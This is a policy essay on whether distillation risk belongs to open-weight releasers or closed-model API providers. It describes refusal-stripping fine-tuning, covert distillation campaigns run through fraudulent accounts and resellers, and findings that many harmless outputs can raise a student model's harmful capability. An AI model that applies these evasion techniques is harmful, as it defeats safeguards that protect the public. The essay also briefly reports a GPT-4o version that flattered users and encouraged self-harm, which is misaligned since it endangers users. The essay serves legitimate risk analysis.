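# Whether distillation risk belongs to the open-weight release or to the closed model's API

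## How a closed model's outputs can make an open model dangerous

Distillation is training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely use it to make small, cheap models that do a few jobs well, but it can also create a danger that neither model poses alone. Suppose one company releases a model that anyone can download but that is too weak to help anyone do serious harm, and another sells access to a much more capable model that it guards against misuse. Someone then trains the downloadable model on the guarded model's answers, producing a model with some of the stronger model's capability and few or none of its safeguards. People disagree about who is responsible for the added risk: the company that released the downloadable model, the company that sold the answers, whoever did the training, or all of them.

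### Open weights, closed models and APIs

A language model is essentially a collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts until the model can predict and produce text. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

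An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five ways such models differ from others: more people can access them, users can alter them more deeply, users can run them on their own machines, the developer cannot take back a released model, and the developer cannot monitor its use. "Open-weight" is a looser term than "open source", which *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves for releases that also include the training data and code. The difference hardly matters for distillation, because a person needs only the weights to train the model further.

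A closed model stays on servers that its developer or a partner controls. Customers use it through a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive its outputs. Because every request goes through the provider, the provider can filter requests and outputs, check who its customers are, and close their accounts. These measures, along with training the model to refuse harmful requests, are the model's safeguards.

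Open and closed are two ends of a scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, lists seven levels of access in a table. At one level, customers can fine-tune a closed model (train it further on their own data) without having a copy of it. But when someone downloads a model, control of that copy passes from the developer to them.

### Distillation, with a harmless example

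For *s1* (2025), a paper about mathematical reasoning, researchers used the API of one of Google's closed Gemini models to collect worked solutions to about 1,000 questions. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on those solutions. The retrained model solved half the problems on AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for high-school students. In the usual terms, Gemini was the teacher and Qwen the student. The researchers never saw Gemini's weights, and Alibaba had no part in the project.

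*The distillation panic*, an essay from Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes distillation as an industry standard. It cites Elon Musk, who answered "Partly" when asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled from OpenAI. Closed-model providers' terms generally forbid customers to build competing models from the outputs, though until recently the providers rarely enforced this. Open-weight models can also serve as teachers. Nvidia used outputs from Chinese open-weight models for much of the later training of its Nemotron models.

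Illicit distillation is large-scale, covert distillation done without the permission of the teacher model's developer. Some sources call it adversarial distillation, and definitions vary. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, limits the term to unauthorised extraction on behalf of a foreign adversary or entities under its jurisdiction. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026), Fedasiuk treats the training technique itself as legitimate and objects to the fraud, meaning the use of fake identities and the evasion of security controls.

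Both definitions concern how the distiller got the outputs, not whether the resulting model is dangerous. A company could use thousands of fake accounts to train a better spreadsheet assistant, while a person with one paid account in their own name could train a harmful model.

### The chain from release to misuse

Five things have to happen before anyone can misuse a distilled open-weight model.

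1. A releaser publishes a model's weights.
2. An API provider sells access to a stronger closed model.
3. A distiller collects outputs from the closed model.
4. The distiller trains the open-weight model on those outputs.
5. A user applies the retrained model to something harmful.

The simplest case involves four parties, or three if the distiller is also the user. Real cases tend to involve more. For example, the API provider may be a cloud company reselling someone else's model. CNAS points out that when a customer uses Anthropic's model Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises customers not to share their inputs and outputs with the companies that made the models. Anthropic may then be unable to see that somebody is distilling Claude.

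Developers can also collect a closed model's outputs through middlemen. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes proxy services that resell access to Claude. Anthropic reports that three Chinese laboratories used these services in campaigns totaling more than 16 million exchanges.

The person who collects the outputs and the person who trains on them may also be strangers. A hobbyist known as Jackrong made *Qwen3.5-27B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled* by retraining a later Alibaba model on examples of Claude's reasoning, most of which another user had already collected and posted online. Jackrong paid for the work personally and put the new weights up for download. The model is meant for coding, mathematics and similar tasks. Its page showed 564,287 downloads in a month, and the people who downloaded it didn't have to distill anything themselves.

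Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a skilled team can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and publish the altered version for ordinary users to download. A model made dangerous by training on a closed model's outputs can spread the same way, so the number of people able to carry out the training is a poor guide to the number who can use the result.

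### What each model supplies

The developer of an open-weight model may have trained it to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away and then run the model on private hardware, where no provider keeps a record. The model will then answer any question, but only as well as its training allows, because removing refusals does not add knowledge.

The closed model supplies capability that the open-weight model lacks, and how much it lacks depends on which open-weight model the distiller starts from. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on a general index of ability and found that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level a publicly available closed model had reached only 93 days earlier. The comparison excludes unreleased closed models, but nobody outside the laboratories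 can buy outputs from those.

Size is the more important qualification. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Someone with modest resources will start from a much smaller model, such as the one Jackrong retrained, which one tester ran on a single consumer graphics card. A smaller model is usually less capable, so the person distilling into it has more to gain from a strong teacher.

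A closed model's refusals to discuss dangerous subjects do not reliably prevent its outputs from making an open model more dangerous. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) showed experimentally that outputs from a well-guarded closed model can raise an open-weight model's harmful capabilities. The closed model's safeguards check one request or answer at a time, but the harm arises later, in a model that the provider does not run.

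Distillation mostly fails to copy a closed model's safeguards. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, warns that a distiller can copy a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. Anthropic also considers illicitly distilled models unlikely to retain them. Both organizations have a commercial interest in discouraging distillation, but they are right about filters, identity checks and account bans, which run on the provider's servers and cannot be copied from a model's outputs. Trained refusals are less clear, because a student model might learn some of them if its training data included examples. A company distilling for a commercial product can also add its own safety training. Neither possibility helps against a distiller who wants a model without refusals.

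### Distillation before release and after release

Public argument about distillation and open weights often runs together two situations that place the releaser very differently.

Sometimes a developer distills a closed model while building its own, then publishes the result. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable model while building Kimi K3, and in the same week defended open-weight models and ordinary distillation. Outsiders cannot yet check the accusation. Fedasiuk, who favours sanctions for such conduct, concedes that the evidence for attributing these campaigns has so far come from the affected companies' own investigations, and wants an independent body able to verify it.

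Even if the accusation is right, it does not show that K3 is dangerous. The British and American government AI institutes tested the model's hacking abilities that week and found them well below those of other leading models.

When distillation comes before release, the same party does both. It knows what it trained on and can test the finished model for dangerous capabilities before letting anyone else have it. The published weights already contain whatever the teacher contributed. The closed model's developer may also detect the distillation before the release. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign, one of the three, while it was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

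In the other situation, a developer publishes an ordinary open-weight model, and an unrelated third party later distills a closed model into it. This happened, harmlessly, in *s1* and in Jackrong's project. Alibaba could not have tested Qwen2.5 with the teacher that *s1* used, because it released the weights in September 2024 and Google released that Gemini model three months later. A developer can still fine-tune its own model aggressively before publication to see how dangerous it might become, but only with the teachers that exist at the time. The weights remain in circulation while closed models keep getting better.

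A model can also go through both situations. A developer distills a closed model and publishes the weights, a stranger trains them on outputs from a newer closed model and publishes the result, and a third person repeats the process with that model. By then there are several releasers and several teachers. Interconnects describes a version of this problem in which a model is trained from scratch on data prepared by a smaller model that had itself learned from GPT outputs. It is not obvious whether the final model counts as distilled from GPT, and it would be very hard to measure how much of its ability came from GPT.

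### Marginal risk and the baseline

Discussions of whether to release a model usually focus on marginal risk, which is the risk that an action adds to what would exist without it. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the term to releasing or deploying a model, where it means the increase in risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The baseline is the state of the world without the action. If a public library already holds a piece of dangerous information, a model that merely repeats it adds little risk.

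Which developer seems to have added the risk of distillation depends on the baseline, even though the models and the harm are the same in either case. If the baseline already includes the closed model's API, publishing the weights appears to add all the danger, because the distiller previously had nothing to train. Selling API access appears to add all of it if the weights are already public, because the distiller previously had no strong teacher.

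The framework that Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024 compares the risk of releasing an open model with a baseline that includes closed models and older technology such as web search. A closed model counts in favour of release if a malicious user could get the same help from it anyway, because publishing the weights then makes little difference. But a closed model also makes public weights more dangerous if someone can distil its capabilities into the open model by training on its outputs. Assessors who treat closed models only as an alternative source of help will miss this added risk.

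Tse and colleagues caution that comparing a model with its baseline on release day does not settle how much harm the release could cause later, since further training can change what the model does. If a much stronger teacher becomes available through an API a year after the weights came out, the open model can become more dangerous than any test at release could have shown, even though the releaser has done nothing new. One can blame the releaser for an act that could not be undone, or the API provider for selling access to a new teacher when the weights were already in circulation.

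The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open who should be responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model to do harm. Distillation adds another candidate, the company whose closed model's outputs made the modification work. How should responsibility for the risk be divided, and should the possibility of distillation change policy by weakening the case for restricting open weights or the case for trusting closed APIs?

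## The case for charging the risk to the open-weight release

The main argument for assigning distillation risk to the releaser is that publishing the weights ends its control over who may retrain the model. The releaser knows this when publishing, so on this view it should answer for what the model can predictably become, even if another company's outputs supplied the extra capability.

Most of the people who argue this way write about the misuse of open weights in general rather than distillation by strangers, and some of their arguments fit distillation better than others.

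### A release cannot be undone

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that reached more than 3 million downloads a month. If evaluators had found a similar fault in gpt-oss, OpenAI could have stopped distributing it, but everyone who already had a copy could have kept using and sharing it.

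*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) opposes publishing the weights of frontier models. It argues that a developer loses every such power over a downloaded copy, so the question becomes "whether the downstream ecosystem can still be controlled at all".

Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are out. A developer who is unsure how dangerous a model might become therefore keeps more options by waiting, although waiting delays the benefits of release.

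Supporters of open weights accept that a developer cannot control or recall weights after releasing them. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by Microsoft, Meta and others, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, which had just published two open-weight models, calls release irreversible.

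Access to a closed model, by contrast, can end suddenly. The US Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) reports that the Department of Commerce used a rarely invoked authority on 12 June 2026 to order a suspension at Anthropic. The letter lists the order among government actions on access to advanced American models, and complains that such unpredictability gives customers a reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models instead. So the power to cut people off also increases demand for models that nobody can cut off.

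For distillation, open weights and APIs differ less than they seem to, because closing an account stops a distiller from collecting more outputs but does not retrieve those already collected. Anthropic could not have recalled the posted examples of Claude's reasoning that Jackrong used, and Alibaba could not have recalled its weights either.

An API provider can still refuse distillers further outputs, including those of each new model it launches, while a developer can't withdraw weights that are already public. This control matters because distillers want outputs from new models. Anthropic reports that when it launched a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

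### Whether safeguards carry over to the student

Nobody can add protections to a downloaded copy of a model, so it matters which protections the copy already has. In its February 2026 account of the three Chinese campaigns, Anthropic claimed that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to retain the teacher's safeguards. It added that "this risk multiplies" if developers open-source such models, because the capabilities spread beyond any single government's control. Anthropic published no tests of the distilled models' safeguards with that claim, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

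*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes a small experiment in which a Llama model was trained on the answers of Meditron, a medical model. On a test of 50 harmful medical prompts, the trained Llama gave unsafe answers to 43, Meditron to 33 and the original Llama to 23.

The student ended up less safe than either model it came from. But a teacher that fails on 33 of 50 prompts has few safeguards to pass on, so the result is a poor guide to distillation from a well-guarded commercial teacher. The original Llama already failed to refuse 78% of the prompts, and some of its answers may have been too weak to count as harmful. If so, part of the increase in harmful answers came from better medical knowledge rather than lost caution.

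*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation can also erode a student model's existing refusals, even when the training tasks are harmless. The main cause was the format of the student's training examples, and the teacher's outputs mattered much less. This strengthens the case for attributing the risk to the open-weight release, because it suggests that refusals built into open weights are fragile even when nobody is trying to remove them.

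A distiller who wants a safer student can do better by deliberately teaching it safety. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) covers experiments in which researchers used a reasoning model to teach safety to other models. A gap between teacher and student remained, and a larger or more capable teacher did not always produce a safer student. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) recommends that developers repeat their safety tests after distillation, since safety properties "do not automatically transfer to derivatives".

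*Copying the Brakes*, by the blogger "just a tourist," argues that a student model may inherit its teacher's limits. A student trained on completed answers learns only from what the teacher produced. If the teacher refuses advanced hacking requests, the training data contains refusals instead of demonstrations.

The blogger thinks this could explain an odd pattern in the British and American tests of Kimi K3, the model that the White House accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic's Fable. K3 scored 32% on a benchmark of browser vulnerabilities, against 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. But it didn't manage to run code of the attacker's choosing, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so on 20.

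The blogger grants that the distillation may never have happened, in which case Moonshot's smaller computing budget or less mature security tools would explain the gap. The experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues also counts against relying on an inherited ceiling, because its student models gained harmful capability from a well-guarded teacher.

Customers can also override a closed model's refusals by fine-tuning it through an API, but lost safeguards matter less when the model runs on the provider's servers, because the provider can still intervene.

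### Answering for what strangers will do

Tse and colleagues hold open-weight releasers to a demanding standard, even though Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind their framework, publishes open-weight models itself. They would judge a closed model as its provider runs it, with refusals and monitoring in place. They would judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced outsider could extract from it, the "upper envelope of what the weights make possible". A test score that is acceptable for a closed model could therefore mean that an open-weight model is too dangerous. They list distillation among the interventions that a worst-case analysis must cover.

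Developers who release open weights very likely foresee that others will retrain them. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

A releaser also cannot rely on the licence to prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence explicitly prohibited this.

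Most organizations that release open-weight models do not test for the risks they can foresee. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed evaluation standards, and most met none.

Foreseeability is hard to limit. Harmless training in general science or computer security can also produce dangerous skills, so anyone who publishes a useful model can foresee that somebody will make it more capable of harm. Casper and colleagues add that exhaustive testing would take too much computing power, and that a model that resists one kind of tampering may still be vulnerable to another. Holding releasers responsible for every foreseeable modification would make them answer for models they have no way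 of examining.

One could narrow the duty by asking how much the misuser needed the release. A misuser who could only retrain an existing model depended on the release completely, whereas one who could have built an equivalent model gained little from it. This doesn't single out the releaser, since the first kind of misuser may have depended just as completely on the closed teacher. But it gives a releaser something definite to test, and OpenAI designed its tests of gpt-oss around that kind of misuser.

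### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

In August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain a model extensively but could not build one like gpt-oss from scratch. It then played the attacker, using its most effective training methods.

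The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then tried to improve its skill in biology by training it to use a web browser and giving it specialist datasets, and in hacking by training it on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

The researchers mainly compared the worst version of gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. If the worst version was no more capable than o3, it would presumably be below that level too. The researchers also compared it in biology with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see what the release would add to what people could already download.

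| Tests | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point ahead on one, behind on the rest | Generally the most capable, though sometimes only level |
| Four biology tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Hacking competitions and simulated networks | Behind in the competitions; both at zero on the networks without hints | Not compared |

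Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance what open-weight models could do. They had not given the other open models the same malicious training, so the comparison understates how dangerous those models could become and probably overstates gpt-oss's lead. In 2025 they wrote that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release. In the 2026 version, published at the ICLR machine-learning conference, they say the results led them to believe the net new harm is limited.

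The tests included training on a stronger closed model's outputs, but only narrowly. For hacking, the researchers had an internal precursor to o3 attempt the training puzzles, then trained gpt-oss on its successful attempts. This brought no real improvement. For biology, they used o3 to insert errors into laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find the errors. Here o3 helped make the exercises, but gpt-oss was not learning to imitate its answers, and the paper doesn't report how much that dataset contributed by itself.

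The study does not show how dangerous gpt-oss could become with the best available teacher, even on the day of its release. OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent the month before and was already treating it as High in biology. The researchers report no training on its outputs, and they tested no teacher more advanced than o3. The hacking result is mildly reassuring, but only about one teacher and one kind of task. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the model's failures on the hacking tasks to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and misusing tools, which a much better teacher might or might not fix.

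The precedent is still valuable. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines has since followed the precedent with its Inkling models. It retrained them to comply with harmful requests and found that they offered no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open models offered. But the company describes only removing refusals and mentions no attempt to add capability from a stronger teacher model. A developer who wants to rule out distillation risk would have to make that attempt.

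### Stronger teachers after release

Even a thorough test would go out of date as closed models improve. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that more capable closed teachers produced larger gains in harmful capability.

Some invented numbers show the size of the problem. Suppose that an open-weight model scores 40 out of 100 on a test of dangerous skill, and that distillation closes 40% of the gap to the teacher. With a teacher that scores 60, the student reaches 48. If a later teacher scores 90, the same weights reach 60, as high as the original teacher. In general, if the released model scores *b*, the teacher scores *T* and distillation closes a share *s* of the gap, the student reaches

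*b* + *s*(*T* − *b*).

The share of the gap that distillation closes may well fall as the gap widens, since a small student can't absorb everything a much larger model does. But the student still improves unless that share falls quickly.

Developers who release open weights can't test them against future teacher models, as Alibaba couldn't with Qwen2.5. One can still assign them the distillation risk by arguing that they should leave a safety margin, as engineers do for loads they haven't measured. Tse and colleagues' recommendation of lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones supports this argument.

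The margin is hard to choose because it depends on a forecast of other companies' products. Suppose that a score of 70 is the danger line and that distillation closes 40% of the gap between a model's score and its teacher's. A releaser who expects teachers to reach 80 could publish any model that scores below about 63, but one who expects them to reach 100 would have to stop at 50. A cautious forecast could therefore rule out many models that would never have caused harm.

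An old release also may not grow more dangerous in the way the formula suggests, because a distiller with access to next year's best teacher would probably start from next year's best open-weight model. If other developers keep publishing better weights, the old model soon adds little to anyone's options. The growing risk then comes from the continued practice of releasing weights and is hard to charge to any one release.

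Individual releasers can take too much comfort from this. Each can truthfully say that its model is barely more capable than those already available, but together they raise the starting point. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers consider absolute as well as marginal risk, so that a series of small steps does not add up to a dangerous level of risk.

### Anthropic's statement and the commercial objection

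Anthropic is the best-known company on the cautious side of this debate, but its position is narrower than its critics suggest. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), it was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign the July 2026 letter led by Nvidia. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei responded on 27 July by denying he had ever advocated a ban on open-weight AI.

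In the statement, published by Anthropic, Amodei says his main worry is that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than America's, and that whether the weights are published is irrelevant to this worry. His secondary worry is that models will be misused for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or will be badly misaligned. He says open-weight models "potentially present a higher risk than closed models" here, because guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". He still opposes banning American businesses from using them, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to launch such attacks.

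Amodei proposes tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He wants testing to establish whether open models pose extra risk, and doesn't want the question to "be decided in advance". He blames distillation on the companies that do it and the state behind them, and considers open weights "far less relevant". He doesn't discuss someone who downloads a harmless model and later trains it on Claude's outputs. His statement therefore supports the irreversibility argument but doesn't assign distillation risk to the releaser.

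Critics point out that closed developers would gain from restrictions on their open competitors. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics including Trump administration adviser David Sacks say scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, with safety rules that entrench the largest companies. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. Amodei grants that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this has never been his goal.

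A commercial motive is a reason to check a claim, but the claim that an open-weight release is irreversible holds up, because Nvidia, Thinking Machines and Z.AI all concede it against their own interest. The objection about motive is stronger against a rule that would make releasers liable for everything distillation later adds to their models. Under such a rule, a closed developer could increase its competitors' liability just by selling access to a better model.

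## The case for charging the risk to the closed model's API

If an open-weight model was harmless at release and became dangerous after someone trained it on a closed model's answers, the new danger came through the API. People who would hold the API provider responsible begin with this argument. The provider also built the capability, sold access to it, and could see the distiller's requests as they came in.

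Few people defend this position in full. Supporters of open weights more often argue that closed models are less safe than they look, or that the law treats open developers unfairly. Some of these supporters see the API provider as the victim of distillation.

### The open letter of July 2026

The open letter that Nvidia, Microsoft and others signed on 24 July 2026 is the best-known defence of open weights, but it does not blame APIs. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) credits Microsoft with coordinating the letter and counts 235 companies that had signed by early August.

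The signatories write that relying solely on closed models is "not inherently safe", because attackers can breach or misuse them and outsiders may not notice when the models fail. They concede that open weights also carry "real and distinct risks", because modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They mostly want to protect distillation, which they call a widely used technique. They ask for targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful extraction from closed models, and here they treat the closed developer as the victim. They do not discuss a third party who uses a closed model's outputs to make an open model dangerous.

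Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. Nvidia gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. The letter's signatures fit that pattern only loosely, because Google and OpenAI, which offer mostly closed models, also signed. So did Microsoft and Amazon, which sell access to other companies' closed models through their cloud services. A rule that assigned distillation risk to API providers would affect all four, which may be one reason the letter doesn't include one.

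### Whether the rules favour closed developers

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, objects to how legislators have assigned responsibility so far. It names five American states, including California and New York, that have sought to codify or expand developers' liability when third parties misuse or modify their models. Closed developers can comply more easily because they keep custody of their models, while open developers cannot supervise the copies. By then, people had shared more than 160,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. According to the commentary, a court might also judge "reasonable care" by emerging customs that come mainly from closed developers' practices.

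Distillation makes this complaint stronger than it is in the commentary. A legal test based on whether a developer kept control of its model will favour a closed developer even while someone is using the closed model's outputs to train another. Attributing distillation risk to the API provider would correct this imbalance, but the commentary doesn't suggest it. It argues that open models should be legal by default and that any restriction should require strong evidence.

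### Where the new capability comes from

In the invented example above, a teacher that scored 60 raised a released model's score from 40 to 48. If the teacher had scored only 40, the released model would not have improved. The releaser did nothing between the model's two scores, so it seems natural to charge the eight-point gain to the teacher's developer.

The argument holds only if the open model was harmless before distillation. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss suggest that some open models are, at least by the developer's own thresholds. Wallace and colleagues found that the hacking abilities of every model they evaluated, including their maliciously trained gpt-oss, were meaningfully below OpenAI's "High" level. But they warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach that level. A developer that released such a model could no longer say that the danger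 came from someone else's closed model.

The provider also has better information than the releaser, which cannot test its model against future teachers. Before launching a closed model, a company can train the best available open-weight models on the new model's outputs and measure how dangerous they become. Kaunismaa and colleagues, some of whom worked at Anthropic, ran an experiment of this kind with an Anthropic model as the teacher, so such a test is feasible. The results would go out of date as better open models appeared, but the provider could repeat the test and change what it sells. This may be the best argument for assigning the risk to the provider, because the provider would be examining models that already exist.

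In the example, 40 of the student's final 48 points came with the downloaded weights, so the teacher did not supply all of the danger. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, made a similar point about Chinese developers in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). She said that distillation works only as part of a larger training process and is unlikely to be the sole or even primary reason those developers keep up. Those companies have large research programmes of their own. A hobbyist who only fine-tunes a downloaded model adds much less, so more of the result comes from the weights and the teacher.

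Dangerous capability can also emerge without distillation from a closed model. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding software flaws, to a small group of organisations. The think tank R Street reports in *Model Panic* that within weeks two security firms got comparable results on the same software by running several older open-weight models in parallel. R Street uses the case to defend open models and doesn't blame APIs. If its account is right, API providers can also argue, as releasers do about their weights, that a determined person could have got the same help elsewhere.

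Even a provider that clearly supplied the capability has another defence. People who sell general knowledge don't normally answer for its misuse, and few would blame a textbook publisher because a poisoner had studied chemistry. AI Frontiers relies on a related principle when it defends open models. It would restrict access to technology that is designed for unlawful misuse or has no other plausible use, but it objects to gatekeeping general-purpose technology on weak evidence. A closed model that explains chemistry to students is also general-purpose, so anyone who uses this principle to excuse the releaser has to explain why it doesn't excuse the API provider.

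### What the provider can see

One possible explanation is that an API provider, unlike a publisher, sees every question its users ask and can refuse to answer more.

Kristian Stout makes the fullest version of this argument in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market. Under the heading "Police the API, Not the Model", Stout argues that an API's owner can see new accounts, payments, proxy use and query patterns long before a regulator can. Some legal theorists would assign liability to the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could prevent a harm at the lowest total cost. Stout thinks the firms that provide access to models may fit that description.

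He also warns of moral hazard. If the government restricts open models whenever a closed model leaks capability, closed developers escape the competitive consequences of their weak security and have less reason to improve it. These developers had warning, because by his account security researchers have documented this way of copying models since at least 2016.

Stout's main example is the White House's accusation that Moonshot distilled Fable. He says this would, if true, be "a failure of API security" and not a leak caused by open weights. But Moonshot would then have both distilled Fable and released the open weights, and the alleged distillation was on an industrial scale. His argument is weaker when someone downloads another developer's open model and needs only a modest number of answers from the closed one. The thousand or so answers behind *s1*, for example, would be hard to distinguish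 from ordinary use.

Fedasiuk agrees that the "primary responsibility for resisting distillation" lies with the leading American laboratories, and calls their APIs "embarrassingly porous". He notes that hobbyists on Discord gained access to Anthropic's most restricted model before its public release. He thinks a company that wants the government to treat its outputs as strategic assets should protect them by verifying customers and watching for suspicious behaviour. He would still sanction distillers as a backstop.

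How much a provider sees depends on how the request reaches it. CNAS says developers have "near-total visibility" into what happens on their own APIs, including each request's text, account and origin, and the customer's behaviour over time. But a distiller can spread one campaign across a developer's API and several cloud companies, so that each sees only a fragment. Routing services that pass requests to many models can substitute their own identity for the customer's. Unauthorised resellers go further, and CNAS found one that lists banned accounts as an ordinary operating expense. The provider still receives the text of each request sent to its model, but it may not know that the requests came from one customer.

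The think tank IAPS draws a similar conclusion in *AI Distillation Attacks*, calling industry defences necessary but insufficient because no single company can solve the problem of resellers. It proposes that the US standards agency develop minimum defensive standards, mainly for smaller model providers, cloud platforms and routing services that lack the expertise to defend themselves. Such standards would make it easier to decide when a provider deserves blame. A company that met them and still lost outputs to a well-disguised reseller would have a much better excuse than one that never checked its customers.

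### Deceived providers

Distillers often lied to get a model's outputs. Anthropic offers no commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The resellers that served the three Chinese laboratories relied on fraudulent accounts. One ran more than 20,000 at once, and new accounts replaced those Anthropic banned. It would be odd to say Anthropic willingly sold to these customers.

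Interconnects proposes calling such campaigns jailbreaking or API abuse instead of "distillation". The legal scholar Bahrad Sokhansanj likewise separates the training from the deception in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026). Anyone with an account can get ordinary outputs, Sokhansanj argues, so distillers most clearly break the law when they get around the provider's access controls.

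A provider has less of an excuse for being deceived if it could have expected the deception. A pharmacy that leaves its medicine cabinet unlocked bears some blame for a theft, though the thief bears more. After the first large campaigns came to light, every major provider knew that resellers existed and roughly how they worked. Deception is also no defence when the distiller opened one account under a real name and paid the bill. That customer may be breaking the terms of service, but the provider knew who was buying the outputs.

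### What the provider earns

API providers keep the revenue from the outputs they sell to distillers while the public bears the risk, which can seem unfair. That revenue probably doesn't tempt closed developers to ignore distillation, because, as CNAS reasons, helping a competitor costs them more than the extra API revenue brings in. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the computer scientist Yoav Artzi suggests that if the claims about distillation hold, closed developers are the ones providing a subsidy, with open models "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp".

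Both replies concern commercial rivals. A closed developer has good reason to stop a company collecting millions of answers for a competing product. It has much less to lose from a person who buys a few thousand answers and builds something dangerous that will never compete with it. The harm then falls almost entirely on other people, which is the usual economic reason for making a seller pay. Providers are also least likely to notice small purchases.

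The complaint about profit fits cloud companies and resellers better than it fits the closed developers. CNAS notes that cloud companies don't depend on any one model staying ahead. Their platforms also offer open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, the three companies that Anthropic accused, so they can earn money from both the teacher model and the student model. An unauthorised reseller earns more when its customers send more requests, and has no reason to ask how they will use the answers.

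### What many harmless answers teach together

Kaunismaa and colleagues found that safeguards that judge one exchange at a time can miss what a student model learns from many individually harmless answers. Fedasiuk similarly argues that a closed model's commercial value lies in its behaviour across millions of conversations, not in its response to any one query.

Supporters of assigning the risk to the API can argue that only its provider can examine the closed model's answers together before training begins. The open-weight releaser never sees those answers, and the eventual user sees only the finished model. A provider that examines answers only one at a time misses what matters for distillation, which is the collection as a whole.

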